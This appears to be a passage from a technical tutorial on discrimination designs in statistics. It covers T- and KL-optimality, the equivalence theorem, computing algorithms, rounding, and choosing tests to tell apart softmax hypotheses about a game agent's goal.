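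A small example shows both steps. Suppose the assumed-true hypothesis gives the agent a 0.7 probability of collecting the coin in test A and 0.9 in test B. Under the rival hypothesis, the agent collects coins only by accident, with the same unknown probability q in both tests. If all the runs go to one test, q can match the probability there exactly, so I(ξ) is zero. With half the runs in each test, the best fit is q = 0.8. The divergences are then 0.028 nats in A and 0.037 nats in B, so I(ξ) = 0.032. This equal split is T-optimal. The KL-optimal design assigns slightly more runs to B, about 53%, which raises the best-fitting q to 0.807 and makes the divergence 0.033 nats in both tests.

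A KL-optimal design can consist of a single test. Aletti and colleagues consider two logistic models for x between 0 and 1. The assumed-true model's log-odds are a quadratic in x, and the rival's are the same except that they have no constant term. At x = 0 the rival's log-odds are therefore zero, and it predicts a probability of 1/2 whatever its parameters are. The KL-optimal design makes every observation there, because anywhere else the rival's free parameters can reduce the difference between the models. If all three coefficients of the assumed-true model are 1, as in a version of the example that Tommasi uses, its probability at x = 0 is 0.731 and each observation yields 0.111 nats.

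Aletti and colleagues also describe a KL-optimal design as one that maximizes the worst-case power of a hypothesis test. For a rival with fixed parameters, Stein's lemma gives an exact version of this connection. If the experimenter fixes the probability of rejecting the rival when the assumed-true model is correct, the lowest achievable probability of rejecting the rival when the rival is correct shrinks roughly like exp(−nD), where n is the number of observations and D is the design's average divergence. Halving D doubles the number of observations needed for the same exponent.

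### How the KL-criterion contains the others

For normal errors with the same variance σ² in both models, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

ln(f₁/f₂) = [(y − η₂)² − (y − η₁)²]/(2σ²).

If the assumed-true model is correct, (y − η₁)² is σ² on average. Since y − η₂ is the same error plus the fixed difference η₁ − η₂, the average of (y − η₂)² is σ² + (η₁ − η₂)². Subtracting leaves

KL(f₁, f₂) = (η₁ − η₂)²/(2σ²), and therefore I(ξ) = T(ξ)/(2σ²).

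The factor 1/(2σ²) is the same for every design, so the KL-optimal and T-optimal designs are the same. The expected log-likelihood ratio, nI(ξ), is half the noncentrality parameter λ = nT(ξ)/σ². The λ of 7.85 that gave 80% power in the one-parameter F test therefore corresponds to an expected log-likelihood ratio of 3.9, or odds of about 50 to 1.

The two designs are still the same if the rival's variance is a free parameter. The best-fitting variance is then σ² + T(ξ), because it includes the misfit of the rival's mean as well as the noise. The criterion becomes ½ ln[1 + T(ξ)/σ²], which is smaller than before but still increases with T(ξ), so the same design maximizes it.

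Tommasi notes that the KL-criterion coincides with Uciński and Bogacka's criterion when the variances are unequal, and with Ponce de Leon and Atkinson's for generalized linear models. To use a different error distribution, the experimenter only has to change the divergence. The following formulas give the divergence for one test in terms of the two means, η₁ and η₂.

| Response | KL divergence |
|---|---|
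| Normal, same variance σ² | (η₁ − η₂)²/(2σ²) |
| Normal, variances v₁ and v₂ | ½[(η₁ − η₂)²/v₂ + v₁/v₂ − 1 − ln(v₁/v₂)] |
| Yes or no | η₁ ln(η₁/η₂) + (1 − η₁) ln[(1 − η₁)/(1 − η₂)] |
| Count (Poisson) | η₁ ln(η₁/η₂) − η₁ + η₂ |
| Log-normal, same variance s² of the logarithm | [ln(η₁/η₂)]²/(2s²) |
| Gamma, same shape k | k[η₁/η₂ − 1 − ln(η₁/η₂)] |

Log-normal and gamma distributions describe positive quantities such as durations, which often have a long tail of large values. In the last two rows, only the ratio of the means matters. Predicted means of 1 and 2 seconds are therefore as informative as means of 10 and 20 seconds, but the T-optimality criterion is a hundred times larger for the second pair.

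The KL divergence also stays the same if the experimenter applies any reversible transformation to the response, such as taking the logarithm of a duration. The squared difference of the means can change, so a T-optimal design can depend on the scale of the recorded data.

### Concavity and continuity

For a fixed θ₂, the average divergence is a sum weighted by the design's shares, so it is linear in them. I(ξ) is the minimum of these linear functions over θ₂, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. If an experimenter takes half of the observations from each of two designs, the value of the mixture is therefore at least the average of the two designs' values, and it can be much larger. In the example with tests A and B, each test alone had a value of zero, while the equal mixture had a value of 0.032 nats.

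Because the criterion is concave, if no small change to the shares improves a design, no large change does either. Aletti and colleagues prove that the criterion doesn't depend on the units of x, as long as adjusting each model's parameters can offset the change of units. For example, measuring a coin's position in pixels instead of meters changes the numbers that label the optimal tests but not their shares.

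Dette and Titoff show that the connection with best uniform approximation also holds for KL-optimal designs. When the rival's best fit under the KL-optimal design is unique, the divergence is the same in every test in the design's support and no larger in any other test. This is why all three tests in the probit example gave 0.017 nats.

Continuity, which means that a tiny change to the design causes only a tiny change in I(ξ), is less automatic. Without it, an experimenter can't be confident that rounding the shares, or stopping a computer search slightly early, does little harm. Aletti and colleagues prove continuity under two conditions. The first is that, for any fixed parameter values, the divergence changes at a bounded rate as x changes. The second is that there is some bound M such that, whenever a version of the rival has a divergence above M in at least one test, another version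 fits at least as well in every test and never has a divergence above M.

The first condition is not enough, and they give a counterexample. Its divergence is a formula chosen for the purpose rather than one calculated from two actual models. The tests are the points between 0 and 1, and as the rival's parameter grows, the divergence concentrates near x = 1. If the design spreads the observations evenly from 0 to 1, the average divergence is 1 for every parameter value, so the criterion is 1. If the design omits an interval next to x = 1, however short, large enough parameter values bring the average arbitrarily close to 0, so the criterion drops to 0.

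This cannot happen with a finite list of tests if every version of the rival has a finite divergence in every test. The divergence is infinite when an outcome has zero probability under the rival but is possible under the assumed-true model, since observing that outcome once would refute the rival. Softmax probabilities are never zero for a finite β, so a pair of softmax hypotheses meets the condition.

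### How much the error distribution matters

López-Fidalgo and colleagues applied their criterion to the Michaelis–Menten model, which describes how the speed of an enzyme reaction depends on the concentration x of the substance the enzyme acts on. Its mean, Vx/(K + x), rises with x and levels off at V. Under log-normal and gamma errors, they compared it with an extended model whose mean adds a term proportional to x and so never levels off.

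Later papers give designs for this comparison with x between 0.1 and 5. They assume that the extended model, with mean x/(1 + x) + x, is true. In the following table, the T-optimal design comes from *Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric models* (Dette, Guchenko and colleagues, 2018), and the log-normal design comes from Dette, Guchenko and Melas (2015). The gamma design follows from the formula above, for a gamma distribution with the same shape parameter in both models.

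| Errors | Tests (x) | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant variance | 0.508, 2.992, 5 | 0.580, 0.298, 0.122 |
| Log-normal, constant variance of the logarithm | 0.1, 1.569, 5 | 0.294, 0.500, 0.206 |
| Gamma, constant shape | 0.1, 1.569, 5 | 0.287, 0.512, 0.201 |

The log-normal and gamma designs are almost the same, because both divergences depend on the ratio of the means and nearly agree when the ratio is close to 1. The T-optimal design is very different. Its efficiency under the log-normal criterion is about 15%, so it would need between six and seven times as many observations as the log-normal design for the same expected evidence. The log-normal design's efficiency under the T-criterion is about 6%.

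The contrast arises because the assumed-true mean grows about 30-fold over the range of tests, from 0.19 to 5.83. Under the log-normal design, the best-fitting rival's mean is off by about 7% in each of the three tests. At x = 0.1 that is a difference of only 0.014, which is easy to detect if the errors are proportional to the mean but far too small to detect if they are equally large everywhere.

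Dette and colleagues compared the T-optimal design with a design for log-normal errors that have the same variance in every test, rather than the same relative size. With a variance of 0.1, their log-normal design had shares of 0.574, 0.308 and 0.118 of the tests at 0.206, 2.826 and 5. They report that the T-optimal design had an efficiency of 65% under the KL-criterion, and the log-normal design had an efficiency of 25% under the T-criterion. In a second example, with a different assumed-true curve, these efficiencies were 84% and 36%.

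The two lower figures look too low. Refitting the Michaelis–Menten curve to the log-normal design as printed gives a T-efficiency of about 53%, not 25%, and the second example shows a similar discrepancy. The design also appears to use the divergence in the opposite order, from the rival to the assumed-true model, since only that version has the same value at all three of the design's tests. The two error distributions lead to different designs here, but the loss from choosing the wrong one is probably smaller than in the published table.

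The error distribution sometimes makes little difference. Dette and colleagues (2015) compared two exponential growth curves with x between 0 and 10, averaging the criterion over 25 combinations of nominal values. They computed one design for normal errors with constant variance and three for log-normal errors with different variance patterns. The design for normal errors achieved 97.8%, 95.3% and 90.8% of the best possible value under the three log-normal criteria. The three log-normal designs achieved 98.1%, 95.1% and 92.3% of the best possible value under the criterion for normal errors.

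In this example the assumed-true mean rises from 1 to 2. Even if the errors grow in proportion to the mean, they only double in size over the whole range of tests, so assuming constant variance is never far wrong. An experimenter who isn't sure about the error distribution can therefore first check how much the predicted mean varies between the available tests. The T-optimal design will probably do if the mean varies by a factor of two, but if it varies by a factor of 30, as in the Michaelis–Menten example, the experimenter should find out how the errors behave before choosing tests.

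The 2018 paper also covers the case where the experimenter can specify the rival's mean but not its distribution. In each test, the criterion uses whichever distribution with that mean is closest to the assumed-true one. Dette and colleagues prove that the T-optimal design is still optimal here if the errors of the assumed-true model are symmetric and bounded and have the same distribution in every test. For log-normal errors, which are not symmetric, the optimal design differed from both the T-optimal and the KL-optimal designs.

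This question doesn't arise for yes-or-no responses, because the probability of a yes determines the distribution. The experimenter only has to worry about whether the hypotheses give the right probabilities.

### Telling two models apart without being able to estimate either

Two models can also have identical means and differ only in their errors. Tommasi gives an example with the Hill model, which biologists use to describe how a response changes with the dose of a drug. The curve has four parameters, including the dose at which the response is halfway between its two extremes. Doses range from 0.01 to 1,500, and with the nominal parameter values the mean response falls from 1.70 at the lowest dose to 0.24 at the highest. In one model the errors have the same standard deviation at every dose, and in the other their standard deviation is proportional to the mean response. Because the rival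 can match the mean exactly, every design has T = 0, so T-optimality can't help choose one.

Lanteri, Leorato and colleagues (2022), in *Designing to detect heteroscedasticity in a regression model*, solve this type of problem by hand. The assumed-true model has a variance h(x) that changes with the dose, and the rival has a single unknown variance. The rival's best-fitting variance is the arithmetic mean A of h(x) under the design. Putting that value into the KL divergence for normal errors and averaging over the design gives

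I(ξ) = ½ ln(A/G),

where G is the geometric mean of h(x) under the design. The two means are equal if all the variances are equal, and otherwise A is larger. An optimal design uses only the test with the smallest variance and the test with the largest. If the largest variance is r times the smallest, the share of the low-variance test is

r/(r − 1) − 1/ln r.

In the Hill example, the variance at the lowest dose is about 51 times the variance at the highest, so r ≈ 51 and the formula gives 0.77. The KL-optimal design makes 23% of the observations at a dose of 0.01 and 77% at 1,500. Each observation yields 0.81 nats on average, so four are enough for an expected log-likelihood ratio above 3, or odds above 20 to 1. An equal split would yield 0.65 nats. The high dose gets more observations because the rival's single variance is far too large there, so tightly clustered responses are strong evidence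 against it.

Lanteri and colleagues checked designs of this kind by simulation. The mean was linear in x, which ranged from 0 to 1, and in one case the variance was proportional to eˣ. With 100 observations, the KL-optimal design placed 58% at x = 0 and the rest at x = 1, and the test rejected constant variance in 93.0% of 10,000 simulated experiments. Spreading the observations evenly over five points reduced this to 69.4%, while splitting them equally between the two ends raised it slightly to 93.7%. Lanteri and colleagues use a large-sample approximation to connect the KL-criterion with power, so small reversals like this one are unsurprising.

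The Hill design can discriminate between the models without a fitted Hill curve, because the analyst can compare the spread of the responses at the two doses directly. But a Hill curve has four parameters, so infinitely many of them pass through the same two mean responses. These curves have different doses for the halfway response, and that dose is often what a biologist wants to know. Tommasi concludes that a design should serve both discrimination and estimation.

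One compromise is to move a fifth of the observations, half to a dose of 60 and half to a dose of 200. The design then has four doses, the minimum for estimating four parameters, and still yields 0.67 nats per observation, 82% of the largest possible value.

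## Computing a design and checking that it is optimal

For most pairs of hypotheses no formula gives the optimal design, so a computer has to search for it. When the search stops, the experimenter needs to know whether the resulting design is optimal or only the best one the search found. The equivalence theorem lets the experimenter check this with one calculation for each available test, instead of comparing the result with infinitely many other designs.

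### The equivalence theorem

The check starts by fitting the rival to the design ξ. Let θ̂₂ be the best fit, and suppose that no other value of θ₂ fits equally well. The experimenter holds the rival at θ̂₂ and calculates its squared gap or KL divergence in every available test, including those to which ξ gives no observations. In the form that Tommasi uses, ξ is T-optimal if and only if

[η₁(x) − η₂(x,θ̂₂)]² ≤ T(ξ) for every test x,

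and KL-optimal if and only if

KL(f₁(·|x), f₂(·|x,θ̂₂)) ≤ I(ξ) for every test x.

The right-hand side is the left-hand side averaged over the design. If no test exceeds that average, no test in the support can fall below it, so every test in the support has the average value. In the earlier example with tests A and B, the equal split wasn't KL-optimal because the divergence in B exceeded the average.

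To see why the theorem holds, suppose that the experimenter moves a small share α of the observations to test x and scales down all the other shares in proportion. If the rival stayed at θ̂₂, the average divergence would change by αψ(x,ξ), where

ψ(x,ξ) = KL(f₁(·|x), f₂(·|x,θ̂₂)) − I(ξ).

The rival's best fit also shifts a little, but θ̂₂ already minimizes the average, so the average is flat there and the shift changes it only by an amount of order α². ψ(x,ξ) is therefore the rate at which the criterion starts to rise as observations move toward x, called a directional derivative. A small move toward any test with positive ψ improves the design. If ψ is positive for no test, no small move helps, and because the criterion is concave, no large move does either. For T-optimality, the squared gap replaces the KL divergence.

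### When several fits tie

This argument fails if two values of θ₂ fit the design equally well. Moving the design toward some test may make one of them fit worse while the other fits as well as before or better. The criterion is the minimum over all fits, so it doesn't rise. A positive ψ for one fit therefore doesn't show that the design can be improved.

Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2014), in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*, state a version of the theorem that covers ties, and Dette and colleagues (2015) extend it to the KL-criterion. A design is optimal if and only if there are weights μ(θ₂) on the tied fits, summing to one, such that

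Σ μ(θ₂) KL(f₁(·|x), f₂(·|x,θ₂)) ≤ I(ξ) for every test x,

where the sum runs over the tied fits. With a unique fit, all the weight goes to that fit and the condition is the same as before. The practical difficulty, as Aletti and colleagues point out, is that the weights are hard to find.

Sometimes one of the tied fits is enough. In their logistic example, the KL-optimal design made every observation at x = 0, where the rival's two coefficients have no effect, so all of their values tie. One of the tied fits gives these coefficients the same values as in the assumed-true model, so the log-odds of the two models differ by exactly 1 everywhere. When both coefficients are 1, the divergence is 0.111 nats at x = 0 and falls steadily to 0.031 at x = 1. No test has a divergence above 0.111, so the design is optimal. A single fit is always enough in logistic regression, because the divergence is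 convex in the rival's coefficients. Taking the weighted average of the tied fits' coefficients therefore gives a single fit whose divergence in each test is no larger than the weighted average of the tied fits' divergences.

### Moving observations to the worst-fitted test

The quantity ψ also shows how to improve a design that fails the check. The algorithm that Atkinson and Fedorov proposed for T-optimality, and that López-Fidalgo and colleagues extended to the KL-criterion, repeats three steps:

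1. Fit the rival to the current design.
2. Holding that fit fixed, find the test in which the divergence is largest.
3. Move a share α of the observations to that test, scaling down the other shares in proportion.

Statisticians call this a first-order algorithm because it uses only the directional derivative. Atkinson and Fedorov's version fixes the values of α in advance. These values must shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Aletti and colleagues instead recommend trying different values of α at each step and using the one that raises the criterion most.

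The algorithm can stop when the design is provably close to the best one. If ξ* is optimal, then

[1 + max ψ(x,ξ)/I(ξ)]⁻¹ ≤ I(ξ)/I(ξ*) ≤ 1,

where the maximum is over all tests. The middle term is the efficiency of ξ, so the experimenter gets a lower bound on it without knowing ξ*. A common rule is to stop once the bound passes 0.99.

Since ψ is the divergence minus I(ξ), the bound equals I(ξ) divided by the largest divergence in any test. If the rival stays at θ̂₂ while the experimenter switches to the optimal design, the average divergence can't exceed the largest one, and refitting the rival can only lower the average. I(ξ*) is therefore at most the largest divergence, which proves the bound.

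In the coin example from the discussion of T-optimality, the assumed-true mean was 10 + x + x² seconds, the rival was an unknown constant, and the optimal design put half the runs at x = −0.5 and half at x = 1. If the algorithm starts with a third of the runs at each of x = −1, 0 and 1 and uses the best α at each step, its first three steps are as follows.

| Step | Runs moved to | Share moved | Best-fitting constant | T(ξ) | Lower bound | Actual efficiency |
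|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10.667 | 0.889 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | x = 1 | 0.25 | 11.000 | 1.000 | 64% | 79% |
| 2 | x = −0.5 | 0.18 | 10.775 | 1.051 | 70% | 83% |
| 3 | x = 1 | 0.15 | 10.959 | 1.084 | 74% | 86% |

The algorithm finds both tests in the optimal design within two steps, but then it slows down. It keeps alternating between them, and each step only slightly reduces the share of runs at −1 and 0, which the optimal design doesn't use. The efficiency reaches 99% at step 95, but its lower bound doesn't reach 99% until step 194, when 1.3% of the runs are still at −1 and 0.

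### Convergence, and how long it takes

Aletti and colleagues prove that the algorithm, with the best α at each step, converges to the set of KL-optimal designs if the rival's best fit is unique at every step. This condition is hard to check in advance for an arbitrary model. For the usual generalized linear models, they show that it holds exactly when the design has enough different tests to determine all of the rival's coefficients. For example, a logistic curve with an intercept and a slope needs two different tests. Each step adds a test and keeps the old ones, so a design that meets the condition at the start should keep meeting it, in which case the algorithm converges.

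An exception occurs when the best α is 1, because that step moves every observation to a single test. In the logistic example, the algorithm reached the optimal design at x = 0 within a few steps and then looped, since the fitting routine could return any of the tied coefficients. Aletti and colleagues avoided this by reserving a small share γ of the observations for a fixed design that determines the coefficients, and optimizing only the rest. This version stopped after two steps with all the remaining observations at x = 0. The smaller γ is, the closer the result comes to a KL-optimal design.

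They also recommend adding a random disturbance to the previous best fit before starting the next one, because starting exactly there sometimes left the algorithm stuck. They merge tests that lie very close together and remove those whose shares have become tiny, because a long search otherwise produces a long list of nearly identical tests.

Convergence can still be slow. When Aletti and colleagues compared a cubic with a quadratic, a problem whose solution they knew, the lower bound took 107 steps to pass 0.99 and 384 to pass 0.995. *An adaptive discretization algorithm for locally optimal experimental design with constraints*, by Schmid, Seufert and colleagues (2026), describes the same slow convergence in other design problems. Algorithms that move observations to one test at a time tend to zigzag near the optimum, and their convergence is generally at most sublinear, so each halving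 of the error takes more steps than the last. In the coin example, the shortfall in efficiency after n steps is roughly 1/n.

Dette and colleagues (2015) attribute part of the problem to the growing number of tests in the design. Their alternative separates the choice of tests from the choice of shares, and each round has two steps:

1. Fit the rival, hold the fit fixed, and add every test at which the divergence has a local maximum.
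2. Find the best shares for the tests now on the list, refitting the rival as the shares change, and delete any test whose share is zero.

For the coin example, one round is enough. With the rival at 10.667, the squared gap has local maxima at x = −0.5 and x = 1, so the list becomes −1, −0.5, 0 and 1. The best shares for these four tests are 0, 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and this design is optimal.

The second step is harder, and Dette and colleagues offer two methods. The gradient method repeatedly moves observations from the test with the smallest divergence to the one with the largest. The other method approximates the rival's predictions by a linear function near the current best fit, which turns the problem into a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem with fast solvers. When they compared two exponential growth curves, averaging the criterion over 25 combinations of nominal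 values, the first-order algorithm took between 298 and 570 seconds, depending on how the variance behaved, while the quadratic programs took between 2 and 5 seconds.

The difference matters less when there are only two hypotheses and one set of nominal values. In the Michaelis–Menten example, the slowest first-order run took only about 11 seconds. But in a problem with 246 model comparisons, the first-order algorithm took 28 and 40 minutes in two cases and failed in a third, while the new methods solved all three.

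For T-optimality with a linear rival, Dette and Titoff use the classical Remes algorithm to compute the rival's best uniform approximation. When approximating 1 + x + x³ by a straight line, the algorithm started from a slope of 1.075 and went to 1.871, 1.751 and then 1.750, the correct value. A set of linear equations then gives the shares of every T-optimal design, whereas the first-order algorithm finds only one.

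Plotting the divergence over all available tests is a good way to check a design, whichever method produced it. Guchenko's *Optimal Discriminating Designs* provides this plot in an R package that computes T-optimal designs, and KL-optimal designs for log-normal errors. The documentation advises restarting the search with different settings if the peaks are not all equally high. This advice is stricter than the theorem, which allows a lower peak at a test outside the support.

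### A finite list as a linear program

An experimenter who tests an agent often has a finite list of scenarios. The rival's parameters can also form a finite list, such as the right-end hypothesis with ten different values of β. Fitting the rival then means choosing the variant with the smallest average divergence. Let D(x,j) be the divergence from the assumed-true hypothesis to variant j in test x. The KL-optimal design is the solution to this problem:

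maximize t, subject to Σ_x ξ(x)D(x,j) ≥ t for every variant j, with ξ(x) ≥ 0 and Σ_x ξ(x) = 1.

The number t is the average evidence per run that the design guarantees against every variant. The objective and constraints are linear in t and the shares, so this is a linear program. Standard software can solve it even with thousands of tests. At least one optimal design uses no more tests than there are variants.

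Suppose there are two tests and two variants. The divergences from the assumed-true hypothesis to variants 1 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.1 nats under test 1, and 0.1 and 0.3 nats under test 2.

| Design | Against variant 1 | Against variant 2 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs in test 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All runs in test 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Half in each | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% in test 1, 60% in test 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

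If a share s of the runs uses test 1, the average is 0.1 + 0.3s nats against variant 1 and 0.3 − 0.2s against variant 2. Raising s increases the first average and decreases the second, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at s = 0.4. Reaching an expected log-likelihood ratio of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1, against both variants takes 14 runs with this design and 30 with either test alone.

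The problem is equivalent to a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The tester picks a test, an opponent picks a variant of the rival, and the tester receives the divergence for that pair. A design gives the probability of picking each test, so it is a mixed strategy for the tester. The opponent can also mix. If the opponent picks variant 1 with probability 0.4 and variant 2 with probability 0.6, the tester receives an average of 0.22 from test 1 (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) and from test 2 (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3), so no design can guarantee more than 0.22. The two players' probabilities match here only because the table of divergences is symmetric.

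The opponent's probabilities are the weights μ from the equivalence theorem with ties. Linear programming software normally returns them along with the design. Both variants fit the 40/60 design equally well, but neither by itself shows that the design is optimal. With variant 1, test 1 has a divergence of 0.4, so the efficiency bound is 0.22/0.4, or 55%. With variant 2, the bound is 0.22/0.3, or 73%, and only the mixture of the two variants gives 100%.

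Ties can also stop the first-order algorithm short of the optimum. Suppose a third test has a divergence of 0.15 nats to both variants, and the search starts with every run in that test. Moving runs to test 1 lowers the average divergence to variant 2, and moving them to test 2 lowers it to variant 1. Neither move raises the guaranteed evidence, so the algorithm stays at 0.15, although moving runs to both tests at once could raise it to 0.22. The linear program avoids this problem because it optimizes all the shares together.

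If the rival's parameters can take any value in a range, a finite list leaves out the values in between, and the program's answer t may be too high. The experimenter can check this by refitting the rival to the resulting design over the whole range. If the best fit gives an average divergence clearly below t, the experimenter adds the fitted parameters to the list and solves the program again. t is always at least as large as the best value any design can reach, and the average divergence after refitting is the current design's actual value. When the two are nearly equal, the design is nearly optimal.

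### Rounding the shares to whole runs

The last step is to turn the shares into whole numbers of runs. Rounding each number of runs separately may not give the right total. In the probit example with 178 runs, the shares of 0.385, 0.240 and 0.375 come to 68.5, 42.7 and 66.8 runs, which round to 69, 43 and 67, a total of 179. When there are only a few tests, the simplest solution is to calculate the criterion for each nearby set of whole numbers with the right total and choose the best.

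The efficiency lost by rounding depends on the shape of the criterion near its maximum. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs*, cite a result by Pukelsheim and Rieder that the loss with n runs is of order 1/n² if the criterion is differentiable and 1/n if it isn't. In the coin example, the criterion is differentiable. With 15 runs, the split closest to the optimum is 8 and 7, and the loss is exactly 1/15², or about 0.4%.

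The 40/60 design is at a kink, where the worst variant changes from one to the other, so even a small departure from the optimal shares noticeably lowers the guaranteed number of nats. With 14 runs, the shares come to 5.6 and 8.4. Six runs of test 1 and eight of test 2 yield 3.2 nats against variant 1 and 3.0 against variant 2. This split therefore guarantees 3.0 nats, 2.6% less than the 3.08 that fractional runs would give. Five and nine runs would guarantee only 2.9. With 144 runs, the best split is 58 and 86, and the loss falls to about 0.25%.

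The experimenter must decide separately whether to keep a test with a very small share of the runs. Dette and colleagues (2015) discuss a design that gives one of its five tests a share of 0.003, which is about 0.3 of a run in an experiment with 100 runs. Dropping such a test usually lowers efficiency only slightly, but it may leave too few tests to estimate the parameters of either model. After any rounding, the experimenter should refit the rival to the actual numbers of runs and recalculate the efficiency bound, which holds for every design, including one with whole numbers of runs.

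## Applying the criteria to probabilities over actions

An agent in a game level can usually do more than two things, such as step left, jump or step right. For each test x, the assumed-true hypothesis then supplies K probabilities p_a(x), one for each action a, and the rival supplies q_a(x,θ₂). For a softmax rival, θ₂ is usually just the inverse temperature β. The KL-criterion becomes

I(ξ) = min over θ₂ of Σ_x ξ(x) Σ_a p_a(x) ln[p_a(x)/q_a(x,θ₂)].

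Nothing else in the criterion changes. Aletti and colleagues point out that their results also hold for discrete responses if a sum over outcomes replaces the integral. With two actions, the inner sum is the one Monteiro Ponce de Leon used for yes-or-no data.

### Why numbering the actions fails

T-optimality is defined for mean responses, so an experimenter might number the actions in order to use it. With three or more actions, the choice of numbers can then change which test is best. Suppose for now that the two hypotheses have no free parameters and give the following probabilities in tests U and V.

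| Test | Hypothesis | Left | Jump | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | Assumed true | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| U | Rival | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| V | Assumed true | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| V | Rival | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If left is 1, jump is 2 and right is 3, the mean action in U is 1.7 under one hypothesis and 2.3 under the other, a squared difference of 0.36. The squared difference in V is 0.16, so U is the T-optimal choice. If the experimenter instead numbers the actions alphabetically, so that jump is 1, left is 2 and right is 3, the squared differences become 0.09 in U and 0.16 in V, and V is the T-optimal choice even though the agent and the hypotheses haven't changed.

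Numeric labels are fine when they measure something, such as how many coins the agent collected. When there are only two actions, the choice of labels doesn't affect the T-optimal design, because changing them multiplies every squared difference by the same factor.

The remedy is to replace the single number with K responses, one for each action. Response a is 1 if the agent took action a and 0 if it didn't. Its mean is the probability of action a, so the K means give the whole distribution. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) treat categorical data this way in *ForLion*. In one of their examples, 3,500 fly pupae received different doses of gamma radiation, and each pupa stayed closed, opened but died, or produced a fly. The response at each dose is a list of three counts. Their designs are for estimating parameters, however, rather than discriminating between models.

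T-optimality also has a version for several responses at once, which Uciński and Bogacka (2005), in *T-optimum designs for discrimination between two multiresponse dynamic models*, base on the sum of the squared deviations between the models. For indicators it averages

Σ_a [p_a(x) − q_a(x,θ₂)]²

over the design. This gives 0.18 for U and 0.32 for V, whatever the actions are called. The KL divergences are 0.275 and 0.585 nats, so both measures now prefer V.

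The KL divergence doesn't depend on the labels either, but it depends on which actions the experimenter records separately. In V, the hypotheses differ only in the probabilities they give to stepping left and jumping. If the experimenter records just "right" or "not right", both hypotheses give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the divergence falls from 0.585 to zero. Merging categories can never increase the divergence, so it is safest to record actions in as much detail as the hypotheses can predict.

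### Hypotheses that nearly agree

Indicator coding makes the labels irrelevant, but the plain sum of squares still ignores whether an action is common or rare. For hypotheses that are close, the approximation to the KL divergence for yes-or-no responses extends to any number of actions. Write p_a = q_a + δ_a, where the differences δ_a are small and sum to zero. Each term of the divergence is then

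(q_a + δ_a) ln(1 + δ_a/q_a) ≈ δ_a + δ_a²/(2q_a).

The first part vanishes when the terms are added up, which leaves

KL(p,q) ≈ ½ Σ_a (p_a − q_a)²/q_a.

This is a squared error that weights each action by 1/q_a. A difference of three percentage points in an action's probability adds 0.0225 nats if that probability is 0.02 under the rival, but 0.00225 nats if it is 0.2.

T-optimality gives the same weights if the experimenter accounts for how the indicators vary. Exactly one indicator is 1 in each run, so they are correlated, and the indicator of a rare action varies less than that of a common one. The usual correction leaves out one redundant indicator and weights the squared differences by the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the covariances are computed from the rival's probabilities, the result is exactly Σ_a (p_a − q_a)²/q_a.

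This sum, multiplied by the number of runs, has the form of Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic, which compares observed counts with expected ones. *Designs for discrimination between binary response models* (1988) uses this connection for responses with two outcomes, basing its designs on a test statistic that agrees in large samples with both Pearson's statistic and the likelihood ratio statistic.

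Suppose the rival hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the assumed-true hypothesis gives them 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17. The approximation gives a divergence of 0.0054 nats, close to the exact value of 0.0055. At this divergence, the expected log-likelihood ratio takes about 550 runs to reach ln 20, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. The approximation is therefore most accurate for tests that need many runs to tell the hypotheses apart.

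### Three tests and two goals

The following example has two actions and two softmax hypotheses. Let d be the value of action 1 minus the value of action 2. The softmax rule then reduces to

P(action 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)).

Tests A, B and C have different values of d under the two goals. The experimenter assumes that Goal 1 is true with β = 1 and allows any β ≥ 0 for Goal 2.

| Test | d under Goal 1 | P(action 1) under Goal 1 | d under Goal 2 |
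|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.731 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.731 | −1 |

Both goals favor action 1 in tests A and B, but they favor different actions in C. If Goal 2's β were also fixed at 1, the divergences would be 0.067 nats in A, 0.083 in B and 0.462 in C. The best design would then put every run in C, and ten runs would be enough to reach an expected log-likelihood ratio of ln 100.

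Refitting β changes the scores. With all the runs in A, the score is zero, because Goal 2 with β = 2 predicts exactly the same probabilities as Goal 1 with β = 1. With all the runs in B, the score is also zero, because Goal 2 with β = 0.5 fits perfectly. In C, no permitted β makes an agent with Goal 2 prefer action 1. The closest fit is β = 0, where the agent chooses uniformly at random. The divergence from 0.731 to 0.5 is then 0.111 nats, less than a quarter of the 0.462 nats obtained with β fixed.

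A combination of tests does better. For a softmax rival with any number of actions, setting the derivative of the average divergence to zero shows that the best β is the one at which the rival earns as much of its own goal's value, on average over the design, as an agent with the assumed-true goal does. If the assumed-true agent earns less of that value than random choices would, the best permitted β is zero.

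In A and C, one action is better than the other by exactly 1 according to Goal 2. That action is action 1 in A and action 2 in C. Goal 2 therefore gives its preferred action the same probability r in both tests. An agent with Goal 1 takes that action 88.1% of the time in A and 26.9% of the time in C. If a share s of the runs goes to A and the rest to C, the rule gives

r = 0.881s + 0.269(1 − s),

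or 0.5 if this is smaller. With s = 0.52, r is about 0.588, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.35. The scores of several designs are as follows.

| Design | Best-fitting β | Score (nats per run) |
|---|---|---|
| All in A | 2 | 0 |
| All in B | 0.5 | 0 |
| All in C | 0 | 0.111 |
| Half in A, half in B | 0.79 | 0.067 |
| Half in B, half in C | 0.19 | 0.100 |
| A third in each | 0.43 | 0.141 |
| 52% in A, 48% in C | 0.35 | 0.2085 |

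The last design is KL-optimal. With β held at 0.354, the divergence is 0.2085 nats in A and C and 0.009 in B, so no test's divergence exceeds the design's average, as the equivalence theorem requires.

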